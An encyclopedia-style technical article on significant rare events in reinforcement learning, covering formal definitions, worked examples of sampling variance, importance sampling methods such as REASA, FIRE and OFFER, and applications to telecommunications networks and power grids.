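# Significant rare events in reinforcement learning

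## What a significant rare event is and why sampling misses it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the control program of a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A significant rare event, or SRE, is a condition in the agent's surroundings that seldom occurs but changes the reward enough to shift the agent's average result. If conditions occur in training at their natural frequency, the agent may encounter an SRE too seldom to learn from it, or never. It can then settle on a way of acting that does well in almost every trial but badly on average. The core methods for dealing with this problem date from 2008 to 2022 and borrow from older engineering research on simulating rare failures in systems such as communication networks and nuclear shields.

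### Policies, returns and environment variables

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

The same policy can earn very different returns in different episodes, partly because the policy may pick actions at random and partly because the world varies. *Contextual Policy Optimisation* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) calls one source of that variation an environment variable, written θ. This is a feature of the situation that the agent cannot observe and that chance sets in the physical world, but that an experimenter can set in a simulator. Examples are the friction of a floor and the power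 of an actuator, the motor that moves a joint, since a weak actuator can stand in for a damaged one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2020) suggests that, for a six-legged robot, θ might describe the state of the legs, from fully working to broken off.

Each setting of θ has some natural probability, and p(θ) denotes that distribution. If R(θ, π) is the return of policy π under setting θ, the expected return is

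J(π) = E[R(θ, π)], with θ drawn from p(θ).

The average also covers all other randomness, including the policy's. When θ can take only a few values, J is the sum of the average returns under each value, weighted by that value's probability. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest J. This objective is risk-neutral, so a disaster counts only in proportion to its size and probability.

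The agent cannot see θ, so it must use the same policy in every setting. If it could see θ, it would go fast in safe settings and slow down in dangerous ones. Instead it has to compromise, and the right compromise depends on how often the dangerous setting occurs and how much it reduces the reward.

Two examples recur in the literature. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) describes a helicopter that learns to fly in a simulator, where a few unusual wind conditions raise the risk of a crash so severe that avoiding it is key to good average performance. *Contextual Policy Optimisation* describes a four-legged robot that must reach a goal quickly, although high speed makes damage to its actuators more likely.

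Naïve training draws the settings θ from p(θ) in every episode. This is appealing because the training data resemble the world the agent will work in, and the average return is an unbiased estimate of J.

### Two formal definitions

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson define an environment with SREs as one in which some low-probability values of θ produce returns of large magnitude, positive or negative, and thereby have a significant impact on J(π). The definition covers windfalls as well as disasters. It also ties the event to its effect on the average, which a small calculation makes concrete. Suppose that θ has only two values, an ordinary one and a rare one with probability p. Let R₀(π) be the return in ordinary conditions and D(π) the amount that the policy loses when the event strikes. Then

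J(π) = R₀(π) − p · D(π).

The event changes J by p · D. A gust that comes once in a thousand flights and takes away 50 points lowers the average by 0.05, which nobody would notice. If the same gust takes away 50,000 points, it lowers the average by 50.

A decade earlier, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, had given a definition in terms of states, the situations in which an agent can find itself from one step to the next. In their model an unusual event can strike at every step. With probability ε(s), which may depend on the current state s, the environment takes over and picks the next state s′ by a distribution g(s′|s). Otherwise the next state follows the normal dynamics f(s′|s, a), which depend on the agent's action a. The chance of moving from s to s′ is therefore

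(1 − ε(s)) · f(s′|s, a) + ε(s) · g(s′|s).

The action a appears in the first term only. A set T of states is then a rare-event state set if it meets three conditions:

1. No action leads into T under the normal dynamics, so that f(s′|s, a) = 0 for every state s, every action a and every s′ in T.
2. The environment can force the agent into T, so that g(s′|s) > 0 for at least one s and one s′ in T.
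3. For the given policy, ignoring the events changes the value of at least one state by a large amount. The value of a state is the expected discounted return from that state onwards, and the comparison is between the true value and the value that the policy would have if f alone governed the world.

Simulation specialists define rarity by probability alone. Frank and colleagues knowingly depart from this usage and are not concerned with events that seldom happen and hardly affect the value estimates.

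The two definitions agree on the main point, that an event must matter to the result, but they differ in when the event occurs. In the 2018 definition, θ is drawn at random once, at the start of an episode, and stays fixed throughout. In the 2008 definition, the event can occur at any step, regardless of the agent's current action. Frank and colleagues have in mind events that the agent does not cause, such as a failed link in a computer network, a gust that rolls a robot over on rough ground, or sudden turmoil in a market where an agent invests.

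This independence applies only to the current action. Earlier actions affect which states the agent visits, and ε(s) can vary between states, so the agent can still make a rare event more likely. It can also change how much harm the event does, for instance by building spare routes into a network before a link fails. The third condition allows for this because it refers to a given policy, so the same link failure can formally qualify as a rare event under a policy that builds a fragile network but not under one that builds a robust network. The definition does exclude disasters that the current action directly causes. The 2018 definition does not exclude them, because θ may affect both the dynamics and the rewards in any way, including ways that depend on the agent's actions.

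Both definitions place the source of the rare event in the environment. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem that falls outside them. It estimates the probability of rare events that arise from random variation in an AI agent's own actions, some of them as rare as one in a billion. The search covers the vast space of things the agent might do, rather than settings such as wind or friction. Plain sampling runs into the same difficulty here, and Yang and colleagues call sampling computationally prohibitive at such probabilities.

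Neither definition sets a number for "rare" or "significant". The 2018 definition uses the terms "low probability" and "large magnitude", and the third condition of the 2008 definition uses the "much greater than" sign without quantifying it. Engineers are no stricter. On what counts as a small probability, Tuffin (2015) writes "How small? Depends on the context" in *Rare event simulation applied to dependability analysis*, though he adds that in critical systems the figure is often between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰. Frank and colleagues tested their method on artificial problems with an event probability of 0.001, which a reliability engineer would hardly call rare. A fixed threshold would probably be of little use anyway, because whether a shift of 50 points in J is large depends on what else is at stake. For an agent choosing between policies, the natural comparison is with the difference between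 those policies.

### Events that change which policy is best

An event can have a large effect on J and still be irrelevant to learning. Suppose it lowers every policy's return by the same amount D. Each J(π) then equals R₀(π) minus the constant p · D, so the policy that is best in ordinary conditions is also best overall. A designer who has never seen the event will still pick the right policy, but will overestimate how well the system will perform, which may matter a great deal when deciding whether to build it.

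Matters are different when the loss depends on the policy. Take two policies, one fast and one slow, where the fast one earns more in ordinary conditions. The event reverses their order if

p · [D(fast) − D(slow)] > R₀(fast) − R₀(slow).

The left side is the fast policy's extra loss from the event, averaged over all episodes, and the right side is its advantage on ordinary days. If the inequality holds and the event is missing from the data, the fast policy will look better in the data even though it is worse on average.

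Ciosek and Whiteson note that an engineer may know that a tornado makes a helicopter unstable without knowing whether the tornado is "important for distinguishing between policies". A tornado that crashes the helicopter under every policy does not help to choose between them, but a strong crosswind that crashes it only under aggressive policies does. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) similarly describe SREs as playing a substantial role in determining the optimal policy in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*. Their example is a robot that, on rare occasions, is much nearer to an obstacle than it estimates, so that a policy that cuts corners will collide where a cautious one would not. The formal definitions do not require an event to distinguish between policies, since a large effect on J or on the value of one given policy is enough to satisfy them.

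A rare event that carries the same penalty for every policy does not affect their ranking if it is absent from all the data, or if the experimenter tests each policy under the same settings of θ. But if each policy gets its own random batch of episodes, the event may occur in one batch and not in the other, and the policy that encountered it will look far worse. This adds noise to the comparison, even though the event has no bearing on which policy is better.

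### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, and the calculations need nothing beyond elementary probability. A fast policy returns 100 in ordinary conditions. With probability 0.001 a rare setting of θ comes up, the fast policy fails, and the return is −50,000. A slow policy returns 90 whatever happens. The expected returns are

J(fast) = 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−50,000) = 49.9

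J(slow) = 90.

The slow policy scores 40.1 points higher on average, so it is the better choice even without any aversion to risk. Compared with the slow policy, the fast policy loses 50,100 points when the event occurs and gains only 10 when it does not, so the slow policy stays better unless the event is rarer than about one episode in 5,010.

Now let an experimenter who does not know these figures try each policy in 100 episodes. One episode avoids the event with probability 1 − p, and the episodes are independent, so all n of them avoid it with probability

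(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 100, this probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. In about nine batches out of ten, the fast policy returns 100 every time and the slow policy returns 90 every time, so the experimenter concludes that the fast policy is better.

Such a batch shows no sign of the error. The reliability of an average is usually judged from the spread of the data, which here is zero, so the standard formula gives a confidence interval from exactly 100 to exactly 100. Tuffin describes the same effect in reliability studies, where simulating a system directly to estimate a tiny failure probability usually gives the confidence interval (0, 0). One hundred episodes without an incident rule out, at the 95% level, only events with a probability above about 3% per episode, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 5%. They don't show how bad a rarer event might be.

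An event of probability p takes an average of 1/p episodes to appear, or 1,000 episodes when p is 0.001. Tuffin gives this figure for ordinary simulation, and *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) repeats it for modern search problems, where p typically shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence under study. However, a run of 1,000 episodes still has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the event, and seeing it at least once with 90% probability takes roughly 2,300 episodes. Frank and colleagues used the same number in their experiments with an event probability of 0.001. They counted 2,300 time steps of the conventional learning method as a single step, so that each one would have about a 0.9 chance of containing the event, and noted that this gave the conventional method a considerable advantage in data.

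### The variance of plain sampling

Seeing the event once is enough to know that it exists. Measuring J takes longer. The return of the fast policy has two possible values that lie D = 50,100 apart, and the variance of such a quantity is p(1 − p)D². The standard deviation is the square root of this:

50,100 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1,580.

The standard deviation of the return, about 1,580, is about 30 times the expected return, although 999 episodes in 1,000 give exactly the same result. The standard error, the typical distance between the average of n episodes and the true expected return J, is the standard deviation divided by √n. For 100 episodes it is about 158, far larger than the 40 points that separate the two policies. To reduce it to 10, the experimenter needs (1,580/10)² episodes, or about 25,000.

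| Episodes of the fast policy | Chance that none contains the event | Standard error of the estimate of J |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 158 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50 |
| 2,300 | 10% | 33 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 16 |
| 25,000 | practically zero | 10 |

In this example, choosing the better policy takes far fewer episodes than estimating the fast policy's J with any precision. A single bad episode lowers the return so much that any batch of up to 5,010 episodes containing at least one ranks the policies correctly, so about 4,600 episodes are enough to choose the slow policy with 99% confidence. This holds because the event is catastrophic relative to the everyday advantage of speed. The difference in episodes needed shrinks when the two policies are nearly equal in J.

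For a fixed effect on J, the number of episodes that plain sampling needs to reach a given standard error grows in proportion to 1/p. Suppose the event becomes 100 times rarer and D becomes 100 times larger. The product p · D is still 50.1 and the expected return of the fast policy is still 49.9, so nothing has changed under either definition. But the variance, which is close to p · D², has grown a hundredfold, and the experimenter now needs about 2.5 million episodes for a standard error of 10.

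The same law governs the estimation of the probability itself. Tuffin's formula for the required number of runs is

n = c² (1 − p) / (r² p),

where r is the relative error that the analyst will accept and c is a constant for the level of confidence, 1.96 for 95%. With p = 0.001 and a relative error of 10%, this comes to about 384,000 runs. Ridder and Tuffin derive the same growth, of order (1 − p)/p, for the plain sample mean. No cleverness in the analysis of the data can get around it, because the information sits almost entirely in the few runs where the event occurs.

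### Why an unbiased estimate is wrong in most batches

The average of a batch drawn from p(θ) is an unbiased estimate of J, which means that the estimates from all possible batches average to J. Individual batches can still give the wrong answer, as they do here nine times out of ten.

In the example, a batch of 100 episodes of the fast policy has an average return of 100 if it contains no event, −401 if it contains one, and −902 if it contains two. These outcomes have probabilities of about 90.5%, 9.1% and 0.4%. The mean over all possible batches is 49.9, the policy's true expected return, but no single batch gives an estimate near that value. Most estimates are about 50 points too high, and the rest are too low by 450 or more. The errors cancel only when averaged over many batches, which an experimenter with a single batch cannot do.

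Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill generalised this point in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2017), with an example where the rare event is a reward. One policy always earns a small amount r. The other earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. If r < p < 0.5, the second policy has the higher expected return, but a comparison based on one trial of each favours the first with probability 1 − p, which is more than half the time. The same can happen with larger samples if r and p are small enough. With r = 0.005 and p = 0.01, a batch of 50 trials of the second policy contains no reward in about 60% of cases, and the worse policy then wins. Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method unfair if it can pick the worse of two policies more often than not, and by this standard comparing plain averages is unfair.

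The problem arises when choosing a policy by comparing estimates. The policy with the highest estimate may not be the best one, even when each estimate is unbiased. If returns followed a symmetric distribution such as the bell curve, the better policy would still have the higher estimate in most comparisons. Rare events make the distribution asymmetric by adding a long, thin tail on one side, which accounts for much of the expected value but few of the samples.

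One could object that expected return is then the wrong thing to care about. Doroudi and colleagues propose an alternative, under which one policy is better than another if it is more likely to have the higher average return over n runs. The better policy can therefore change with n. In the example of the fast and slow policies, the fast one is better for anyone who intends to run it fewer than about 693 times, because up to that point the chance of avoiding the event entirely is above one half. For a fleet of robots that will make a million trips, it is clearly worse. The alternative suits someone who wants to win a single trial of fixed length. However, three policies can beat each other in a circle, so that none is best. The alternative also doesn't account for how much a policy loses by, which is hard to accept when the rare event is a helicopter crash. The work on SREs uses expected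 return.

### From measuring to learning

The policies discussed so far were fixed, and the experimenter only had to compare them. A learning agent changes its policy after each small batch of episodes. Policy gradient methods are the standard example. At each iteration they sample a batch, use it to estimate the gradient of J (how J would change if each policy parameter changed slightly), and move the parameters in the direction expected to improve J. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson identify two ways in which SREs disrupt this procedure under naïve training. If the event never appears, the method can converge to a highly suboptimal policy. If it appears occasionally, it adds variance to gradient estimates that are already considerably noisy.

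The two-policy example becomes a small learning problem if the agent chooses the fast mode in a share x of its episodes and the slow mode in the rest, and learns x. The expected return is J = 49.9x + 90(1 − x), which falls by 40.1 points as x goes from 0 to 1, so the agent should learn to reduce x to 0. At x = 0.5, a batch of 100 episodes contains about 50 fast ones, and the probability that none of them meets the event is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. In such a batch, fast episodes earn 10 points more than slow ones, so the agent raises x. In the other 5% of batches, at least one fast episode meets the event, and the returns very strongly favor the slow mode.

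The effect of a rare disaster on the policy depends on the learning method. REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient methods, uses a fixed learning rate, so the size of its step follows the size of the estimated gradient. The rare correction then has the right weight on average, but it comes as one large jump that can ruin whatever else the policy has learned. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) protects against this jump by limiting how far each update may change the policy. The same limit applies however large the disaster, so about nineteen ordinary batches that push the policy towards speed may outweigh the one batch in which speed led to disaster.

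*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a paper on training language models, bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient when the reward is zero except on an event of probability ε. For any direction in which the parameters could move, this ratio is the absolute value of the average single-sample gradient estimate divided by the root mean square of those estimates, and it is at most √ε. For ε = 0.001 the bound is about 0.03, so a single episode gives almost no usable information about which way to move the parameters, and it takes on the order of 1/ε episodes before the signal is as large as the noise. The size of the reward cancels out of the ratio, so doubling the penalty for a crash doubles the noise along with the signal. The result does not carry over exactly to a task where ordinary episodes also earn varying rewards, but those rewards add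 noise of their own and are unlikely to help.

Research on rare events long concentrated on estimating their probabilities and paid less attention to optimising when they are present. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that, outside reinforcement learning too, standard sampling-based algorithms become inefficient when the quantity to optimise depends on rare events, because informative samples are scarce. The problem also extends beyond policy gradients. In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul and colleagues consider Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the return to decide which policy to try next and needs very few trials. They expect it almost surely to fail if it treats θ only as noise and samples it from p(θ), again because the events occur too rarely for the method to learn a suitable response.

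In a simulator, the experimenter can set θ directly instead of leaving it to chance. Training can draw θ from an altered distribution q(θ) in which the dangerous settings are common, and some methods then weight each result by p(θ)/q(θ) to recover the correct average. If the rare setting in the worked example came up in half of all training episodes, a batch of 100 would miss it with a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. The experimenter needs to know which variable to change and to know p(θ) at least roughly, because without the event's true probability, the experimenter can't tell whether the right figure for the fast policy is 49.9 or 99.9.

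## Link failures in a telecommunications network

Frank and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a practical problem, a fibre-optic network that links ten North American cities. The traffic between each pair of cities starts at 3 to 60 gigabytes per second and grows by about 3% a year. A new link costs $500,000 a mile, and each additional 25 gigabytes per second of capacity costs $30,000 a mile. The operator earns $1,000 per mile per day for each gigabyte per second that the network delivers, and pays $200,000 per mile per hour for each one that it fails to deliver. A 12-hour outage therefore costs as much as 2,400 days of normal service earn.

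The cheapest way to connect ten cities is a tree, a network of nine links with no loops. Each link fails on a given day with probability 1/1460, or about once in four years, and stays down for about 12 hours. Because a tree has only one route between any two cities, a single failure splits the network in two and stops traffic between the parts.

The 2008 paper estimates the expected return of one simple policy, which keeps the tree and adds capacity whenever a link reaches 90% utilisation. This task is known as policy evaluation, and it does not involve searching for a better design.

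### Importance sampling in the two-policy example

Importance sampling rests on a short identity. If the simulator draws θ from q(θ) instead of p(θ), multiplying each return by p(θ)/q(θ) leaves the average unchanged:

J(π) = Σ p(θ) · R(θ, π) = Σ q(θ) · [p(θ)/q(θ)] · R(θ, π).

The only condition is that q gives some probability to every setting that can occur under p.

In the example of the fast and slow policies, the fast policy returns 100 in ordinary conditions and −50,000 in a rare setting with probability 0.001. Suppose the simulator now produces the rare setting in half of all episodes. Each rare episode then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so its return of −50,000 enters the average as −100. Each ordinary episode has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so its return of 100 enters as 199.8. The mean of −100 and 199.8 is 49.9, which is the correct expected return. The two possible weighted returns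 are about 300 points apart, compared with 50,100 before weighting, so the standard deviation drops from about 1,580 to 150, and a standard error of 10 takes about 225 episodes instead of 25,000.

The number of episodes needed no longer depends on how rare the event is. If the event becomes 100 times rarer and the loss 100 times larger, plain sampling needs about 2.5 million episodes, while sampling the event half the time still needs about 225. Repeating the calculation with other values of q shows that the choice of q does matter.

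| Share of episodes with the event | Standard deviation of a weighted result | Episodes for a standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (natural rate) | 1,580 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 510 | 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 183 | 340 |
| 1/3 | 141 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 225 |
| 0.9 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 3,160 | 100,000 |

Sampling works well here when between a tenth and a half of the episodes include a link failure. If the share is much higher, ordinary episodes become rare. At a share of 0.999, each ordinary episode has a weight of 999, and the estimate is worse than with no correction.

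The variance is smallest when q(θ) is proportional to p(θ) · |R(θ, π)|, which samples each setting in proportion to the size of its contribution to the average. In the example, the event contributes 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 in absolute terms and ordinary conditions contribute 99.9, so the event should occur in 50/149.9, or about one third, of the sampled episodes. If all returns have the same sign, this q makes every weighted result equal J, and one episode is enough. But computing this q requires J, so an adaptive method starts from a guess and improves q as its estimates improve.

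### How REASA works

In the network a link can fail on any day, so the correction has to work at every step and not once per episode. Frank and colleagues build it into temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating the value V(s) of each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the method makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small learning rate. The bracket is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate V(s) with a newer one that uses the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. The agent can therefore learn every day and need not wait for the end of a ten-year episode. A common variant, TD(λ), also adjusts the states visited earlier. It keeps a number for each state, the eligibility trace, which rises when the agent visits the state and then shrinks by the factor γλ per step, and it adjusts each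 state in proportion to its trace.

The algorithm of Frank and colleagues is called REASA, for rare event adaptive stochastic approximation. It uses their model of the environment, in which the next state follows a rare-event distribution g with probability ε(s) and the normal dynamics f otherwise. The simulator lets the experimenter replace ε(s) by another probability ε̂(s), which starts at one half. REASA then repeats six steps:

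1. Choose an action by the fixed policy.
2. Trigger a rare event with probability ε̂(s). Draw the next state s′ from g if the event occurs and from f if it doesn't.
3. Compute the weight w, which is ε(s)/ε̂(s) after an event and (1 − ε(s))/(1 − ε̂(s)) after an ordinary step.
4. Compute the corrected error w · [r + γV(s′)] − V(s), and use it to update the value of s and, through the traces, of earlier states.
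5. Update one of two running averages for the state s. After an event, update X(s), the average of ε(s) · [r + γV(s′)]. After an ordinary step, update Y(s), the average of (1 − ε(s)) · [r + γV(s′)].
6. Set ε̂(s) to |X(s)| / (|X(s)| + |Y(s)|), but keep it between a small number δ and 1 − δ.

The weights are simple because f and g are the same in the simulator as in the world, so they cancel when p is divided by q. REASA needs to know how often the event strikes but not what it does or how the system normally behaves. (The formula for the weights in the 2008 paper tests whether the current state s is a rare-event state. It has to be the next state s′, as in the algorithm in Frank's master's thesis (2009).)

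Step 6 is the rule for sampling in proportion to contribution. X(s) estimates how much rare events contribute to the value of s, and Y(s) estimates how much ordinary steps contribute. For the fast policy in the example, X is −50 and Y is 99.9, so the share for rare events is about one third, as before. The limits δ and 1 − δ ensure that both kinds of step keep occurring and that the weights stay bounded.

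Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values, but not how fast. The rule in step 6 is only approximately the best one, because it compares average contributions and ignores how much outcomes vary within each kind of step. A short calculation shows that comparing root mean squares instead minimizes the variance of a one-step estimate. The two rules agree if outcomes from a given state do not vary within either kind of step. In his thesis, Frank concedes that proportional sampling may not be best when rewards are random.

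### The random-chain experiment

The first test used small artificial environments with ten ordinary states and one rare-event state. From each ordinary state, the system could move to one of seven randomly chosen other ordinary states or, with probability ε = 0.001, to the rare-event state. An ordinary step earned about 1 point, while the rare event had a mean reward of 10/ε, or 10,000 points. The rare event therefore contributed about 10 points per step on average, ten times as much as ordinary rewards.

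Frank and colleagues compared REASA with TD(λ), run with the event occurring at its natural rate, and with ASA, an earlier adaptive method that is given all transition probabilities and can change each of them. They averaged the results over 70 runs. The curves run to 5,000 steps, but each TD(λ) step represents 2,300 transitions, so they cover 5,000 transitions for REASA and 11.5 million for TD(λ).

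REASA still had the smaller error. Its curve was almost indistinguishable from ASA's, so changing only the frequency of the event gave nearly all of the benefit. This is perhaps the more useful result, because few real simulators allow the control that ASA needs. However, these environments suit the method very well, since they have only one kind of event and its reward is huge and always positive.

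### The network experiment

The ten-city network has far too many states for a table of values. Frank and colleagues described each state by 270 yes-or-no features, which record which links exist, which are down and how heavily each is used. They estimated the value of a state as a weighted sum of these features. Storing a separate ε̂ for every state was no longer practical, so this version of REASA learns a single event probability for the whole network.

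REASA's estimate of the tree's value settled within 2,000 episodes of ten simulated years each. TD(λ)'s estimates varied widely and converged slowly, although they reached the same value in longer runs. Each episode takes a lot of computation because the program has to route the traffic again for every simulated day.

TD(λ) probably converges slowly because of the discount factor of 0.95 per day. A reward three months away counts for only about 1% of its size, so the value of the starting network depends heavily on whether a link fails in the first few weeks. Ten years of a nine-link tree contain about 22 failures even at the natural rate, but most of them come too late to affect this value much.

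After 10,000 episodes, REASA had raised the daily probability of at least one failure to 0.155. In a tree with nine links, each link therefore fails about once every 54 days instead of once every 1,460.

The natural probability of 0.00896 that Frank and colleagues give for comparison does not fit their other figures. Nine links that each fail with probability 1/1460 give about 0.0062. A failure probability of 1/1000 per link would give the printed number, which the thesis repeats, so it may be left over from another version of the simulator. The error probably did not distort the comparison. TD(λ) doesn't use this number, and it eventually reached the same value as REASA. The two methods should have disagreed if REASA's weights had used a failure probability almost 50% too high.

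### What the method needs and where it failed to help

The experimenter must know beforehand which states count as rare events and the probability ε that they occur. Frank and colleagues suggest that ε could come from known failure rates, and they expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. A wrong ε biases the estimated return, and running more episodes does not remove the bias. If the experimenter in the two-policy example assumes a probability of 0.002 when the true value is 0.001, importance sampling gives an expected return of −0.2 for the fast policy instead of 49.9.

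Weights can also bring back the variance they are meant to remove, because a method that corrects a whole sequence of steps multiplies their weights. With the probabilities of the network experiment, an ordinary day has a weight of about 1.18, but thirty ordinary days in a row have a combined weight of about 130. Frank and colleagues reduce this problem by describing normal and rare-event states with separate features, which lets their algorithm leave out part of the correction.

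The 2008 algorithm, REASA, evaluates a fixed policy. In his thesis, Frank also combined it with SARSA to learn a policy. SARSA is a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent started without a network and could build or upgrade one link per day. On the ten-city problem, the combined method learned no faster than plain SARSA, and its results varied only slightly less.

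Frank traces this to the order in which the agent learned. In its early episodes it built very large networks, and in later ones it learned to stop at a reasonable size. In a highly connected network, traffic takes another route when a link fails, so failures hardly affect the return. The agent spent most of its training on policies for which link failures were not significant rare events, so extra failures taught it little. Oversampling an event can speed up learning only if the agent tries policies whose return the event lowers.

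### FIRE and server failures

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule from REASA to a problem in edge computing where those conditions hold. In edge computing, small servers at mobile base stations run applications for nearby users. When a user moves, the operator may move the user's service profile (the data and programs that the application needs) to a closer server, which shortens delays but uses energy. The operator can also keep a backup on a second server, which uses resources in every time slot and is useful only if the first server fails.

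FIRE trains the operator's policy in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, where failures can be frequent without harming anyone. Its basic algorithm, ImRE, replaces temporal-difference evaluation by Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The corrected error is

w · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)] − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all next actions b. The weights and the rule for ε̂ are the same as in REASA. Siew and colleagues prove that ImRE converges to the optimal policy for the true failure rate. They call this policy risk-averse, but the weights make the objective risk-neutral, and the policy pays for a backup only if this is worth it on average.

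The operator's choices do not affect whether a server fails, so ImRE can store one failure probability per state instead of one per state-action pair. With nine access points, it stores 360 probabilities instead of 32,400. Siew and colleagues add two neural-network versions for larger problems.

Siew and colleagues' first experiment has one user who moves between nine access points. Failures occur at a natural rate of 0.01 per time slot. A failure without a backup carries a penalty of 500, while normal delays carry penalties between 2 and 10. Going without a backup therefore adds an average penalty of about 5 per time slot, roughly the same as an ordinary delay, but that penalty is concentrated in about one slot in a hundred. The researchers trained each method ten times and then tested the policies with failures at their natural rate. Training with importance sampling led to lower penalties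 during failures and overall, but higher penalties in normal operation.

Some of the baselines could not use backups, so their poor results provide little evidence about importance sampling. The informative comparison is with the baseline that could use backups but experienced failures at the natural rate. It avoided high failure costs in some runs but not others, as one would expect if training depends on how many failures happen to occur. The pattern was similar with 13 users, and with 100 users who shared two services across two cities. In these larger tests, a simple rule that places copies where users are most likely to go also did fairly well.

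The single-user version is an actor-critic method, in which one neural network chooses actions and another estimates how good states are. Its printed formula applies the weight to the value of the current state, but the weight should apply to the reward and the value of the next state. Since the weights average to 1, this does not undo the increase in failures, and the method would train the policy for more failures than really occur. The policy still had the lowest average cost at the true failure rate, but it may keep more backups than it should. The multi-user version applies the weight correctly.

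### Power grids and communication networks in 2025 and 2026

Raising the frequency of failures without applying weights is simpler, and is a reasonable way to test whether a policy can cope. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a simulated attacker disconnects power lines at random, with a limit of either two or four attacks a day. Under the lower limit, policies trained on several objectives kept going almost 40% longer than policies trained on one, and under the higher limit about 24% longer. Such a test shows which policy is more robust under heavy stress, but it does not estimate J. In the two-policy example, the fast policy would score −24,950 without weights if the event occurred in half of all episodes.

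Other recent work on grids keeps the weights but estimates risks instead of training a policy. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) studies a common fault in which one of the three phases of a power line briefly switches off and then reconnects. The disturbance is nearly always harmless, but occasionally it overloads a distant line or transformer. Measuring a probability of one in a thousand would take about 100,000 plain simulations. Each run covers ten seconds, and each simulated second takes half a minute to compute, so running them one after another would take almost a year.

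Almada and colleagues therefore fit a much faster approximate model to the detailed simulator and combine it with the cross-entropy method, an adaptive form of importance sampling. The method simulates a batch of faults, selects those that cause the longest overloads, and shifts the sampling distribution towards faults like them. After several rounds, it draws a fresh batch and weights the results. It adjusts the probability of a fault on each of 329 lines and the average time before the line reconnects, whereas REASA adjusts a single number per state. The method produces an estimate of the risk and a map of which faults endanger which equipment. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026), which also looks for dangerous faults in power grids, notes that the cross-entropy method is efficient only if the family of distributions it searches suits the event.

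In some systems even the weights are unknown. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025) deals with congestion in queueing networks, where the probability of interest may be about 10⁻⁵. Speeding up arrivals in the simulator changes how often the queues reach each length in the long run, and the ratio between the old and new frequencies usually has no formula. The paper estimates this ratio from simulation data with a reinforcement learning technique for evaluating one policy on data from another. In a test with two queues in a row, this method had lower errors than a traditional form of importance sampling.

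López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, divide the path to a rare failure of a wireless network into stages, such as degraded service, a serious disruption and a failure to recover in time, without altering any probabilities. When a simulation reaches a new stage, the program saves its state and later starts many new simulations from the saved states. The probability of the failure is the product of the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. If three stages each have a probability of 0.1, the failure has a probability of 0.001, but no single stage is hard to observe. By their approximate formula for the variance, the method needs about a twelfth as many runs in this example as plain sampling does for the same precision. An operator can also use the saved states to compare responses to trouble from the same critical starting points. The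 method depends on failures building up gradually, and a fibre link that breaks without warning has no intermediate stage from which to restart.

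## A car on a hill whose landscape shifts once in a hundred episodes

REASA and FIRE require the experimenter to know the rare event in advance, such as a broken link or a failed server, and only have to find out how often the simulator should produce it. Ciosek and Whiteson designed OFFER for someone who can set the wind, the friction and much else in a simulator but doesn't know which of these settings matter. OFFER learns the policy and the sampling distribution q(θ) at the same time. The name is short for off-environment reinforcement learning, because the agent learns about the true environment from data produced in an altered one, much as an agent in off-policy learning learns about one policy from data produced by another.

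### The shifting landscape

The main test is a variant of mountain car, an old benchmark in which a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb straight out. The car has to back up one slope to gather speed for the other, and it collects penalties until it escapes. Ciosek and Whiteson added a chance event that applies to a whole episode. With probability 0.01, the landscape shifts to the right and every penalty becomes 1,000 times as large. Because of the shift, the car has to change direction at different places.

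Suppose for simplicity that an episode costs 1 point in the ordinary landscape and 1,000 in the shifted one. The expected penalty is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99 + 10 = 10.99,

and the rare case accounts for about 91% of it. A learner that somehow reduced the ordinary penalty to zero would still have removed only 9% of the total.

### Learning the policy and the distribution together

Let φ be the parameters of the policy and ψ the parameters of q. In the simplest mountain-car tests, ψ is a single number, the probability of the shifted landscape. After each episode, OFFER updates φ to raise the expected return and ψ to make later gradient estimates less noisy.

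The update of φ is a policy gradient step with an importance weight. OFFER estimates the gradient from one episode as

w · Σ γᵗ · uₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

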